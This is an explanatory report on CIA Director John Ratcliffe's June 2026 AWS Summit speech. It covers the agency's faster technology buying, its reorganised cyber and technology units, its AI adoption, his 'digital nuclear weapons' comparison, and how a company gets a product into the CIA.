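# The CIA's cooperation with US technology companies, as announced by John Ratcliffe in June 2026

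## What Ratcliffe announced on June 30, 2026

On June 30, 2026, John Ratcliffe, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave a speech about technology at the AWS Summit in Washington, D.C., a conference that Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds for the public sector. He said that the CIA had changed how it works with American technology companies, and listed faster buying, a single office for companies to approach, reorganised technology departments and wider use of artificial intelligence (AI). Several of these changes had been made months earlier.

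Amazon ran the summit from June 29 to July 1 at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, and entry was free. Ratcliffe and Energy Secretary Chris Wright both appeared in the June 30 keynote session, which was scheduled for 75 minutes. The audience came from government and industry, so Ratcliffe was addressing the agency's current and prospective suppliers as well as fellow officials. ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) records that Tulsi Gabbard had spoken at the event a year earlier as Director of National Intelligence, the official to whom the CIA director reports.

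The speech was unusual for Ratcliffe. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that he doesn't speak publicly very often. It is his only entry in the list of speeches and transcripts in the CIA's *News and Stories*. The entries just before it date from September 2024, when the director was William Burns, who has eleven entries between April 2022 and that month. Amazon described the speech as Ratcliffe's "first public remarks in office". The Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) more cautiously calls it his "first major public speech as director", which is probably more accurate, since a list of speeches may not include every interview or hearing.

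The CIA collects and analyses intelligence about other countries, carries out covert action (secret operations abroad on the president's orders) and works against foreign spies. According to the CIA, its director also oversees all the intelligence that the US government gets from human sources. Technology makes spying harder because an officer who meets a source in a foreign city now has to deal with cameras, phone records and other digital traces. In a written statement for his confirmation, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published, Ratcliffe named "ubiquitous technical surveillance" as a challenge to human intelligence collection. Technology also gives the agency new tools, many of them made by private companies. The CIA (2026) explained its work with US technology companies as a way to keep up with the latest technology available.

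### The measures, in the order of the speech

Ratcliffe began with recent operations in Venezuela and Iran. He spoke at length about the search for a crewman of an F-15E fighter that Iran had shot down, and credited the rescue to the CIA's technology. He then said that adversaries were working to steal American advances, and described what the agency had done about its own use of technology.

1. Faster buying. The CIA was moving towards a goal of completing most technology purchases within six months, he said, under a new Acquisition Framework (its rules for buying commercial technology faster) and a Procurement Executive (its chief buying official). The CIA had announced the framework on February 9, 2026. Ratcliffe now added a result: nearly 400 acquisitions in six months.

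2. The Office of Corporate Partnerships. This office gives companies a single point of access to the agency. Ratcliffe spoke of it as already established and gave no founding date. The CIA had not mentioned it in the February press release, so the speech may have been its first public appearance.

3. The Directorate of Mission Systems. The CIA turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a department for cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, without the old directorate's duties in offensive cyber operations and open-source intelligence. Ratcliffe called the change recent; The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* places it in 2025.

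4. The Center for Cyber Intelligence. Ratcliffe had raised the CIA's cyber espionage unit to a mission center, the agency's term for a unit that brings together officers of different kinds to work on one subject or region. He did so in October 2025 without a public announcement, as The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* had revealed before the speech.

5. Wider use of AI. Ratcliffe spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and said the agency would do all it could to give officers the best tools. He named no product and no supplier. The CIA's use of the technology had been public knowledge for more than a year: The Washington Times (2025) had quoted a CIA official, Lakshmi Raman, on generative AI (AI that produces text and other material) that summarised and searched documents on the agency's top-secret network and helped analysts to challenge their own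 arguments.

Raman is the agency's chief AI officer, and *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*, a GovCIO Media & Research article, describes a standing AI strategy behind such tools, so the fifth measure continued an existing programme. Only the partnerships office can fairly be called new. The other news was in details, such as the figure of nearly 400 acquisitions and an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and make it easier to find and use.

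The measures Ratcliffe announced are CIA decisions about its own rules and departments. He announced no agreement with the technology industry, and the measures do not require any company to do anything. The CIA published no contract or list of partner companies with the speech. Bloomberg reported, in a story republished by Insurance Journal, that Ratcliffe did not name any new contractors. He also did not break down the nearly 400 acquisitions by supplier, product or price, so the number alone does not show whether the agency bought large systems or small software licences. The only sizeable corporate offer that day came from Amazon, which used the summit to announce up to $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies.

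### The companies he named

Ratcliffe named four companies in the speech. According to the CIA's text, he recalled praising American rocket boosters that can land upright at his confirmation hearing, where he attributed that success to partnerships with firms like SpaceX. For that reason, he said, early in his tenure "I invited Elon Musk to CIA", and he also invited leaders from Amazon, Google, Dell and other companies.

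The trade publication FedScoop gave a different account. Its article *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* quotes Ratcliffe as saying that the new Office of Corporate Partnerships "has already opened its doors" to companies like SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. An office already dealing with these four companies would be evidence that the new arrangement works and that they were among the first to use it, whereas an invitation to headquarters in the first months of a director's term is a courtesy or an opening conversation.

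The official text supports only the invitations. Bloomberg's story in Insurance Journal, published before the CIA released the text, also says that Ratcliffe had invited Musk and executives from the other three companies early in his tenure. FedScoop probably conflated the invitations with the new office because Ratcliffe mentioned them directly after introducing it. *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026), a story by the French news agency AFP in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, says Ratcliffe acknowledged having met Musk and the heads of the other firms. Those meetings probably took place, but the official text doesn't mention them.

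Ratcliffe's naming of these companies is weak evidence of new business. Amazon was already a longtime CIA supplier, and he did not link Google, Dell or SpaceX to any purchase or project.

### The prepared text and the spoken words

The CIA published the speech on July 16, sixteen days after Ratcliffe gave it, as "Remarks as Prepared for Delivery", so the text is his script, not a transcript. Quotations from reporters in the hall show that he followed the script closely but not word for word. Two other trade outlets, MeriTalk and GovCIO Media & Research (in *AI Center Stage in New Federal Science, Intelligence Initiatives*), recorded some of the differences.

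| Subject | CIA's prepared text | Spoken words, as quoted | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reorganisation | "a fundamental reshaping of CIA's approach to technology" | "the fundamental reshaping of the CIA's entire approach to technology" | The Record |
| Red tape in buying | "We're stripping away cumbersome red tape" | "We've stripped away all of the cumbersome red tape" | MeriTalk |
| Number of purchases | "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months" | "Almost 400 acquisitions in just the last six months" | GovCIO Media & Research |
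| Human judgement | "only people can decide which path to follow" | "only people can decide which is the right way to go" | Insurance Journal |

Most of these are small changes that speakers ordinarily make when working from a script. The line about red tape matters more, because its tense shows whether Ratcliffe was describing finished work. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the CIA has stripped the red tape away, while GovCIO Media & Research, quoting the same passage, has "We're stripping away", as in the script. At least one of the two outlets misheard or tidied the sentence, so the press quotations are not a perfect record either.

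The figure of nearly 400 acquisitions covers the six months before June 30, a period that began at the end of December, about six weeks before the CIA announced the Acquisition Framework. FedScoop nevertheless dated the purchases to the months since the framework's launch. Some of them were made under the old rules, unless the agency was already applying the new ones before it made them public.

A larger gap is that the prepared text does not mention Amazon's credits. Yet Amazon wrote that Ratcliffe had "confirmed" that the CIA would use the programme to strengthen the backbone of its entire IT architecture, and GovCIO Media & Research reported that he "indicated" as much. FedScoop attributed the point to Amazon. The prepared text has a very similar phrase about IT architecture, but in a passage about the new Directorate of Mission Systems. Ratcliffe may have added a remark about the credits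 on stage, which would explain both Amazon's and GovCIO's accounts. It is also possible that his remark was vaguer than "confirmed" suggests and that Amazon applied his phrase about IT architecture to its own product.

Neither a recording nor a verbatim transcript of Ratcliffe's speech appears to be public, so the best available record is the CIA's script, checked against several reporters' quotations. The year before, ODNI had published a transcript of Gabbard's conversation on the same stage, including the host's introduction.

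### How the press told it

AFP led with the most striking line, in which Ratcliffe likened the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, to "digital nuclear weapons". Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) carried the agency's story in English. Its headline is accurate, but the comparison was one sentence near the end of a speech mostly about buying and organisation, and Ratcliffe said it had come up in talks with the president's advisers. The Estado de Minas headline is a little stronger than his words, because it says he "defines" the models as such weapons, while the script says "akin to".

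The trade press, whose readers work in government or sell to it, gave more space to the measures themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, highlighted Ratcliffe's argument that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. The Record treated the speech as a progress report on promises he made during his confirmation, which is close to how the script reads.

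The main reorganisation had already happened when Ratcliffe spoke. The Directorate of Mission Systems existed, and the Center for Cyber Intelligence had been a mission center for eight months. Bloomberg's story in Insurance Journal nevertheless said he "promised to make organizational changes", and the Washington Examiner wrote of "plans to overhaul" the agency's approach. That wording better fits the data work, which Ratcliffe did describe in the future tense. In the script, the agency is still moving towards a six-month goal for most purchases, but other outlets reported this goal as an achievement. The Record described the CIA as cutting the time it takes to adopt technology to roughly six months, and Amazon wrote "under six".

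Two later accounts made claims that the prepared text does not support. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that presents US export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic as a response to Ratcliffe's comparison. The government had imposed those controls on June 12, eighteen days before he spoke, according to AFP's story in Estado de Minas. The Romanian newspaper Bursa, in *Digital nuclear weapons*, credited Ratcliffe with the view that AI's effect on national security justifies "an unprecedented level of control and surveillance", including over access to advanced models. He did not argue for this in the prepared text, where he said the CIA had to move fast, be aggressive and correct its course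 as it went.

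## Technology among the CIA's priorities since January 2025

At the AWS Summit, Ratcliffe traced the measures to a choice he made when he became director. He said he had made clear then that emerging technologies were "right up there with China as our top priority", and that the focus had not changed eighteen months later.

The CIA does not publish how it divides its money and staff among subjects, so outsiders cannot check such a ranking directly. They can compare the claim with what Ratcliffe told the Senate shortly before he took office and with how he has since reorganized the agency.

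### What he told the Senate

At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on January 15, 2025, Ratcliffe promised "above all" to keep to the CIA's mission of collecting intelligence, analysing it and carrying out covert action (transcript in *Open Hearing*, 2025). He then named several "organizational priorities". The first was talent, because he thought the agency tolerated complacency in some cases and needed more people with scarce skills. He discussed technology next, then turned to China.

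Judging by his remarks, Ratcliffe ranked China above technology. He recalled that, as Director of National Intelligence in Trump's first term, he had judged China "far and away our top national security threat". He said that AI and quantum computing would define the future of national security, but he used no comparable superlative for technology.

In Ratcliffe's testimony, however, China and technology were hard to separate. He moved from one to the other by saying that America's adversaries, "and one in particular", understood that whoever won the race in emerging technologies would dominate the world. Technology seems to have mattered to him largely because China was competing in it, so it may not be very useful to ask which ranked higher.

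Reporters emphasized different parts of the hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA pick* (2025) treated China as the main point. The Washington Times (2025) led with technology, and reported that Ratcliffe wanted American spies to stop adversaries from winning the technology race, including through operations to undercut their supply chains. The Star's *CIA director nominee vows to increase focus on China and emerging technologies* (2025), a South China Morning Post story, put both subjects in its headline. At least some reporters therefore saw technology as a leading theme in January 2025, well before Ratcliffe had any new measures to announce.

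Ratcliffe declined to discuss his collection priorities, the subjects on which the CIA tries hardest to obtain secrets, in an open session, but offered to do so in the classified hearing that followed. The list he gave in public covered how he would run the organisation. When he spoke of a "top priority" in June 2026, he may have meant a ranking that the public has never seen.

Ratcliffe also had priorities other than technology and China. He told Senator James Lankford that the CIA must not neglect counterterrorism while concentrating on China and Russia. Once in office, he created a hub for the fight against drug traffickers and cartels, a former intelligence official told The Record. The public evidence supports the claim that technology was among his main priorities from the beginning, but does not show that it ranked as high as China.

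### Technology as a target

Ratcliffe told the senators that technology was "both a tool and a target" for the CIA. The agency adopts technology by buying or building it for its officers to use, which requires engineers, buyers and security reviewers. It also tracks what foreign states can do with AI, quantum computers, hypersonic weapons or surveillance systems. That work depends on spies with access to foreign laboratories and ministries, and on analysts who understand what the spies bring back. The CIA could do well at one job and badly at the other because they need different people.

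Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that the Intelligence Community, the group of US agencies that includes the CIA, had to be "better organized to collect on the development and use of advanced technology" by adversaries.

The main public evidence of progress on this comes from remarks that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, made on April 9, 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technology and national competitiveness. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting to follow how China and other adversaries use AI and other advanced technologies. These reports can cover semiconductors, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity, or research and development abroad.

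The published account of the doubling gives neither a starting number nor a starting date. An increase from 50 reports to 100 would mean something very different from an increase from 5,000 to 10,000. It is also unclear how much the CIA's reporting grew overall. If the agency had doubled its output on every subject, technology's share would be unchanged, and the figure would not be evidence of a higher priority.

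The total also depends on how the agency classifies its reports. A report on Chinese chip factories could count as economic, military or technological intelligence, so a change of labels could raise the total without any new information. Even a real increase in the number of reports would not show that they were good or that they changed officials' decisions. The public has only the ratio, but the congressional intelligence committees can ask for the underlying numbers, which is some reason to think that Ellis did not invent the increase.

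Other former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This does not contradict Ellis, because their complaint was about several agencies and the protection of American technology. The CIA may be writing twice as many reports about foreign technology while the government as a whole still falls behind in stopping theft.

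### Technology as a tool

Ratcliffe's June speech was mostly about adopting technology. Of the steps he listed, only the promotion of the Center for Cyber Intelligence bears directly on gathering intelligence abroad, and he presented even that partly as a way to protect American infrastructure. He did not repeat Ellis's figure or name an office that studies foreign technology. He mentioned foreign threats, such as the use of drones in Ukraine, mainly to explain why the CIA had to modernise.

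The occasion explains much of the speech's balance between topics. Ratcliffe could discuss purchasing rules with an audience of suppliers and officials far more freely than he could discuss what the CIA knows about Chinese laboratories. The time he gave each topic is therefore poor evidence of how the agency divides its effort.

The companies Ratcliffe addressed in his June 2026 speech were part of his answer to a problem he had raised at his hearing. He had told the senators that innovation had moved from the public to the private sector over the decades and that the CIA had "struggled to keep pace". His prepared text, *Ratcliffe Opening Statement* (Ratcliffe, 2025), also praised the recently created post of Chief Technology Officer as an attempt to build ties with technologists outside the agency, but that sentence does not appear in the transcript of what he said.

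In January 2025 Ratcliffe had wanted CIA officers to spend periods working in the private sector, and he had wanted new ways for mid-career specialists to join the agency. He mentioned neither goal in his June 2026 speech. He may not have abandoned them, but when he described the agency's progress he talked about purchases and departments and said little about the people he had once put first.

### Three units reorganised

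Ratcliffe's changes to the CIA's structure, which involved three units, are better evidence of the agency's priorities than his speeches because they affect who has access to the director and to resources.

| Unit | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Cyber Intelligence | Inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation since 2015 | Mission center from October 2025, reporting directly to Ratcliffe |
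| Directorate of Digital Innovation | Duties included offensive cyber and open-source work | Directorate of Mission Systems, for cybersecurity, data and infrastructure |
| Transnational and Technology Mission Center | Mission center created in 2021 | Broken up, with its work moved to other offices |

The Center for Cyber Intelligence gained the most. It manages the agency's cyber work, from strategic analysis to operations, and the technology that espionage requires. Some of its hacking depends on traditional spying, because an officer may have to recruit someone with access to a computer or enter a dangerous place to reach it. The public learned most about the center in 2017, when WikiLeaks published the "Vault 7" files describing CIA methods for breaking into phones and turning Samsung televisions into listening devices.

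As a mission center, the unit has priority access to money and staff, and its leaders report directly to Ratcliffe. A former Trump administration official told The Record that the promotion made the center "more of a player at the table". A former CIA official described it as a "huge outfit with a huge budget", so Ratcliffe was strengthening an already powerful part of the agency.

CIA spokeswoman Liz Lyons said the change would strengthen cyber operations in support of the president's priorities and improve the intelligence that policymakers receive about foreign cyber threats. In April 2026, Ellis said the promotion was "paying dividends already". According to Defense One, he credited it with new tools in the field and more access to priority targets, but he gave no examples. Examples are unlikely to become public, since they could warn the targets.

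This is the clearest case of Ratcliffe doing what he told the Senate he would do. When Senator Angus King asked him about deterring cyberattacks, Ratcliffe said he hoped to develop the tools "necessary to go on offense against our adversaries", and that others would decide when to use them.

The former CIA official doubted that the agency would be the one to provide deterrence. If the government wants to deter attacks through cyber operations, the official said, the job will fall to the Pentagon, and it is unclear what will happen when US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, also wants to be more aggressive. The objection seems strong, because deterrence requires an adversary to know that it will suffer consequences and roughly who will impose them, while the CIA's usual work depends on secrecy. In June 2026 Ratcliffe nevertheless called the center a "sword" with which to "deter, degrade,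 and disrupt" attacks on infrastructure, though it may be more useful for disrupting attacks than for deterring them.

The "shield" in the same passage was the Directorate of Mission Systems, which looks after the agency's own systems. The reorganisation puts the hackers in a unit of their own and the supporting systems in another, which resembles a split that Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, had urged at the hearing. Cotton said that people who collect intelligence, by handling spies or hacking computers, were the CIA's main effort and that everyone else supported them. Ratcliffe agreed, but it is not known whether he had Cotton's scheme in mind for the reorganisation.

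One argument for this arrangement is that a department responsible both for breaking into foreign networks and for keeping the CIA's databases running may neglect the databases because that work is duller. Ratcliffe also promised that the change would "dramatically strengthen" the agency's IT architecture, but he offered no way to measure this, such as fewer system failures or faster searches.

He also did not say in the speech who had taken over the open-source work, which draws on material that anyone can obtain. This work is especially important for tracking foreign technology. An analyst can learn a good deal about a country's technology without stealing anything, because scientists publish papers, companies apply for patents and governments announce research programmes.

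### The end of the technology mission center

The breakup of the Transnational and Technology Mission Center is harder to reconcile with the stated priority. The CIA created this center and the China Mission Center in 2021, under Ratcliffe's predecessor William Burns, to formalize its focus on the two subjects. Ratcliffe abolished the technology center in the autumn of 2025, but The Record reported no similar change to the China center. If the CIA kept a mission center for China but not for emerging technology, the two were not obviously "right up there" together as priorities.

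The former intelligence official told The Record that a director raises a unit to a mission center because the subject is plainly important or because he considers it "a huge strategic priority". Ratcliffe's supporters can reasonably apply that argument to the cyber center, but it also counts against him for removing the same status from the technology center.

The CIA appears to have broken up the center because its work duplicated that of other offices. According to The Record, the center had looked for new technologies that could help the CIA gather intelligence, and its functions went to offices doing similar work. If several offices were already testing the same products, closing one might speed up adoption. A specialist on Chinese semiconductors might also do better work among China experts than in a separate technology center. The CIA told Congress about the changes, and the long government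 shutdown that autumn may explain why it did not announce them publicly. The reasons Lyons gave concerned the cyber center, so the public record contains little of the agency's own case for closing the technology center.

Ratcliffe had not promised to keep the technology center he closed, though his remarks would probably have led a listener to expect him to build on it. The Star reported that he would continue Burns's "good work" and mentioned both mission centers in the same sentence, but in the transcript he used that phrase only for the China Mission Center. He called the creation of the technology center "an acknowledgment" that technology was an important target, and immediately added that much more had to be done.

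The more serious doubt is about who now tracks foreign technology. The Record described the center as a scout for useful tools, while Ratcliffe had cited it when he spoke about foreign capabilities, so it probably had a part in both adoption and tracking. Several offices now publicly handle adoption, including the Directorate of Mission Systems and the Office of Corporate Partnerships, and the Center for Cyber Intelligence covers cyber threats. The CIA has not publicly named a successor to track foreign work on quantum computing or biotechnology. Several offices may share that job successfully, but each could easily put it second to its other work.

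The best available evidence against this doubt is Ellis's announcement, about six months after the breakup, that reporting had doubled. Without dates for the increase, though, it is impossible to tell whether it came before or after the breakup. The reorganisation as a whole fits a priority on cyber operations and the agency's own technology better than a priority on tracking foreign technology.

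### "Digital nuclear weapons"

Ratcliffe's best-known remark about technology, as worded in the script, was that "it would not be misplaced" to refer to the capabilities of frontier models "as akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not name the national security and economic advisers he had discussed the models with, and it is unclear from his wording who first made the comparison. The remark was not a statement of government policy, although Sputnik's headline, *美国中情局局长：白宫将人工智能视为数字核武器* (2026), attributed the view to the White House.

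Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, also published a different version of the remark. In its Chinese translation, Ratcliffe says the models would be comparable to digital nuclear weapons if people used their capabilities improperly. This condition would limit the comparison to misuse, whereas without it the comparison rests on what the models can do.

Ratcliffe probably did not state the condition that Sputnik reported. The CIA's script does not include it, and The Record, which quoted his spoken remarks, did not report it. The Record's quotation begins mid-sentence, at the word "misplaced", so it does not completely rule out a condition earlier in the sentence. But a translator could easily have turned "misplaced" into "misused", which would explain Sputnik's version even if Ratcliffe followed the script.

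Ratcliffe did not explain in June which capabilities he meant. He could plausibly have meant cyberattacks. Two months earlier, Defense One had reported that intelligence agencies and their suppliers were discussing an unreleased Anthropic model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and that attackers could also use. In the script, however, the comparison comes directly after a sentence about AI raising the stakes in the competition with adversaries. He seems to have used it mainly to say that AI can shift power between states and that the CIA therefore has to master the technology.

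The analogy with nuclear weapons is reasonable as a statement about importance, but much less helpful as a guide to what a government should do. A nuclear weapon has essentially one use, and governments keep it away from almost everyone. Companies sell the public access to frontier models, which people use mostly for ordinary work. Ratcliffe himself wanted to give new tools "to every officer in every position".

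Nuclear weapons and AI models also spread differently. A state that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and fairly difficult to hide. A trained model is a collection of numbers that a thief can copy, although running it still takes powerful computers. The comparison is also weak on deterrence. Nuclear powers deter each other because each knows roughly what the other's weapons would do to its cities. No government has comparable knowledge of what a rival could do with a frontier model, and those capabilities may change with the next release.

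### The same comparison in December

On December 5, 2026, Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed Ratcliffe on stage at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual conference at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library in California. Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the Associated Press, reported that Ratcliffe again compared AI to nuclear weapons and explained the comparison more fully than before. He said that nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that influenced the international balance for decades, and that AI could do the same for whichever country led in it.

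The history is less encouraging than Ratcliffe made it sound. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of secrets its spies had stolen from the American programme. An early lead in AI could be similarly short. Ratcliffe said the United States was ahead of China in the most powerful models but acknowledged that China had narrowed the gap in some areas.

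Ratcliffe also said, in Enikos's translation, that whoever wins today's technology race will lead the world of tomorrow. He used almost the same sentence before the Senate in January 2025, and for nearly two years he has consistently made this point and linked technology to China. As in June, he insisted that people must make the final decisions.

Technology was only one subject of the interview. CP24's *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), another Associated Press story, focused on Russia, Iran and Cuba. It also reported a rare public exchange about the CIA's tracking work, in which Baier asked about the possible smuggling of advanced American chips into China and about security concerns involving Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Ratcliffe was vague, saying he did not want to give a classified answer in public, but he said the CIA had identified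 national security concerns and made sure policymakers knew of them.

On the same day, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and called for a global agreement on AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Ratcliffe has used the nuclear analogy to argue for winning the AI race, but it can support Metreweli's position at least as well. After 1945 the nuclear powers competed for a lead, but they also negotiated limits on testing, the spread of weapons and eventually the size of their arsenals.

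## How a company gets a product into the CIA

A small firm with software that CIA analysts could probably use, such as a tool for searching audio recordings in foreign languages, first has to reach someone at the agency who wants it. An analyst who likes the product cannot simply buy a licence and install it, because the CIA must first check the company, negotiate a contract and have security specialists examine the product. If the results are acceptable, an official grants an authority to operate, the formal approval a system needs before it may run on the agency's networks.

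Ratcliffe said in June that the whole process had often taken three years or more. The CIA's Acquisition Framework of February 2026 is meant to shorten it. An unnamed CIA official, quoted in Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026), said that slow government buying hindered new companies and kept the agency from quickly getting technology it needed.

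The CIA does not appear to have published the framework's text. Outsiders know it from a short press release and officials' remarks, so the firm would have to learn the rules for several steps by applying.

### First contact

The Office of Corporate Partnerships, the "single point of access" that Ratcliffe announced, should make first contact easier, but the CIA has not announced who runs it, how many people work there or how a company can reach it. The CIA's official biography of Ratcliffe credits him with several new organisations, including the Directorate of Mission Systems and a mission center for the Americas and counternarcotics, but does not mention this office. The biography gives only examples, so it may omit the office just because the office is small.

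Ratcliffe said the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with" because of its security requirements and its poorly coordinated outreach to individual companies. Poor coordination mostly affects companies that several parts of the agency already want to talk to. Four CIA offices might call Amazon or Dell in the same month, while a firm with forty employees is more likely to get no calls. The new office may therefore be most useful to large suppliers, although Ratcliffe did not restrict it to them.

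On the *Technology Collaboration* page of its website, the CIA invites companies to choose among "multiple avenues" according to their size and the maturity of their product. The page does not list the Office of Corporate Partnerships as one of them.

| Route | What it is | What it offers a company |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Labs | The agency's in-house research laboratory | Joint research, often with universities |
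| Digital Gateway | A team in the Directorate of Mission Systems | Industry events and competitions for prototype contracts |
| Office of the Procurement Executive | The agency's buying office | A vendor portal with contract opportunities, and briefings |
| In-Q-Tel | A non-profit investor that works with the CIA | Investment in startups and assessment of their technology |

The CIA also points companies to two Pentagon bodies, the research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military.

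A single point of access could coexist with all these routes if the new office listened to what a company sells and sent it to the right team. That would help, since an outsider is unlikely to know whether speech software belongs with a laboratory or a buying office. But the office would have to be easy to find, and the CIA still directs newcomers to a general contact form. It promises a reply within 45 days if it is interested, so a firm it does not want may hear nothing. Those 45 days are about a quarter of the six months in which Ratcliffe wants to complete most purchases, but the agency probably doesn't count them, because in February it described the process as starting when it defines a requirement.

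In-Q-Tel is the best known of the other routes. The CIA launched it in 1999 to find and fund startups whose products could serve intelligence and defence agencies. In-Q-Tel can give a young company money and a technical examination by people who know what the agencies need, but it cannot guarantee a customer. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) describes an example, an agreement that the Pentagon made with the CIA and In-Q-Tel in autumn 2026. In-Q-Tel will look for companies in six fields, including applied AI and hypersonics, and examine their technology. But the Pentagon still has to find a "transition sponsor" for each product, in practice an office willing to adopt it. The aim is to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months.

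The CIA was trying to work with unfamiliar companies before Ratcliffe arrived. Juliane Gallina, who then led the Directorate of Digital Innovation, had set up a team called Digital Futures to guide vendors new to the agency. According to GovConWire's *CIA's DDI Pursuing Better Relationship With GovCons* (2025), she said the team had brought more than 350 new vendors into the CIA's "procurement ecosystem" in 2024, but stressed that being in the ecosystem did not mean having a contract. For a pitch day on AI products, 103 companies submitted 203 ideas, and the directorate asked 46 of the companies to present.

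Much of this outreach continues under other names. Twice a year, the old directorate held DDImagine, an event that the CIA's *Strategic Vendor Management* page advertised as a look into "the art of the possible". The CIA's *Digital Gateway* page now uses the same phrase to describe DMS Connect, which takes place once a year. Digital Gateway also runs an unclassified event series for companies that have not traditionally worked for the government, and the imaginary firm should probably begin there.

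### Vetting the company

If a CIA team likes the audio software, the agency still needs to know who owns the firm and who could put pressure on it before signing anything. Government agencies that handle secrets typically look at a firm's foreign investors, finances, suppliers and the places where its programmers work. A startup that took its first money from a fund with ties to the Chinese state could fail this review even if its product is excellent.

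The CIA announced in February that it would centralise vendor vetting. It did not describe the old arrangement, but the change suggests that different parts of the agency had run their own checks, and that a company selling to two of them might have answered the same questions twice. A single check should save time for both sides, but a mistaken rejection could now shut a company out of the whole agency.

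The CIA has not published the criteria for the check, how long it usually takes or how long a favourable result lasts. It also has not said publicly whether a rejected company learns the reason or can appeal. FedScoop's *The CIA wants to turbocharge commercial tech buying* reported that the agency had released new processes for vetting and IT authorization alongside the framework, so companies in contact with the CIA may have seen more detail than the public has.

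A cleared company gets permission to sell to the CIA and better information about upcoming work. The agency runs an industry day where current and prospective vendors that it has already cleared can learn about near-term and future business opportunities. Newcomers can register for an unclassified version of the vendor portal, but they are likely to learn about upcoming work later than established suppliers.

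### The contract

In a traditional government purchase, officials write detailed requirements, invite bids, compare them and put their choice through a series of reviews. Each review has a purpose, such as preventing favouritism or waste, but together they can take so long that the software goes through several versions before anyone signs a contract.

Efstathia Fragogiannis, who became the CIA's procurement chief in November 2025, is responsible for shortening this step. ExecutiveGov reported that she had been director of contracts and senior procurement executive at DARPA. On a panel at an intelligence conference, she said the CIA had cut the number of acquisition reviews and encouraged its staff to look for steps they could simplify. GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies 'Operate in the Gray' to Accelerate Acquisition* reports that she wanted officials to be "more comfortable operating in the gray"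 and less dependent on established processes that "can overbuild compliance".

Ratcliffe also described delegating decisions to the lowest possible level, so that the people closest to a problem make them. This probably needed no new legislation, because the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 already lets the agency's leaders delegate most of their buying powers. For the audio firm, delegation could mean that the head of a translation team's contracting office approves the purchase without waiting for a board several levels up. Neither the amount of money such an official may now commit nor the number of reviews that Fragogiannis removed is public.

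Ratcliffe called both the framework and the Procurement Executive new, but the CIA had a Procurement Executive at least five years earlier. INSA's *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (2021), an account from an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, reports a talk by Margaret Augustine, who held the post in May 2021. Her office had also established a "strategic framework for acquisitions", and she also wanted to streamline buying "at the speed of mission", a phrase Ratcliffe used in June 2026 about giving officers new tools. If Ratcliffe is right about how long purchases still took when he became director in January 2025, her reforms did not make the agency fast, which is a good reason to wait for results before judging the new framework.

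The firm might also get a contract through a prototype. In its February announcement, the CIA promised "clear pathways" to bring in prototypes quickly under its "unique authorities", but MeriTalk's *CIA Unveils New Acquisition Framework* noted that the agency gave no specifics about those authorities. Digital Gateway's Commercial Launchpad gives a better idea of what the agency means. It is a Commercial Solutions Opening, a type of competition in which a government body asks for commercial products that could meet a need, instead of specifying exactly what it wants built. The CIA announces each call on the vendor portal, companies propose what they have, and the winners get prototype projects.

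The agency awards these projects through other-transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. The Pentagon has used such agreements for much longer than the CIA. According to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from a non-profit that does research for the government, executive orders and Pentagon directives now call for their wider use to obtain commercial products. Gallina said the CIA had not used one until autumn 2024, when her directorate made the first award. By spring 2025 the directorate had made five, each of which had taken months, and she wanted to issue them "much, much" faster.

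For the audio firm, a prototype project might mean that twenty analysts try the software on a limited set of recordings. Even if they like it, the firm still needs a larger contract. The law allows the Pentagon to follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a second competition, if the first round was competitive and certain other conditions hold. The CIA has not disclosed how many of its prototypes become regular purchases. A small company would want to know, because a successful trial that doesn't lead to a larger contract can still take up a year of its best engineers' time.

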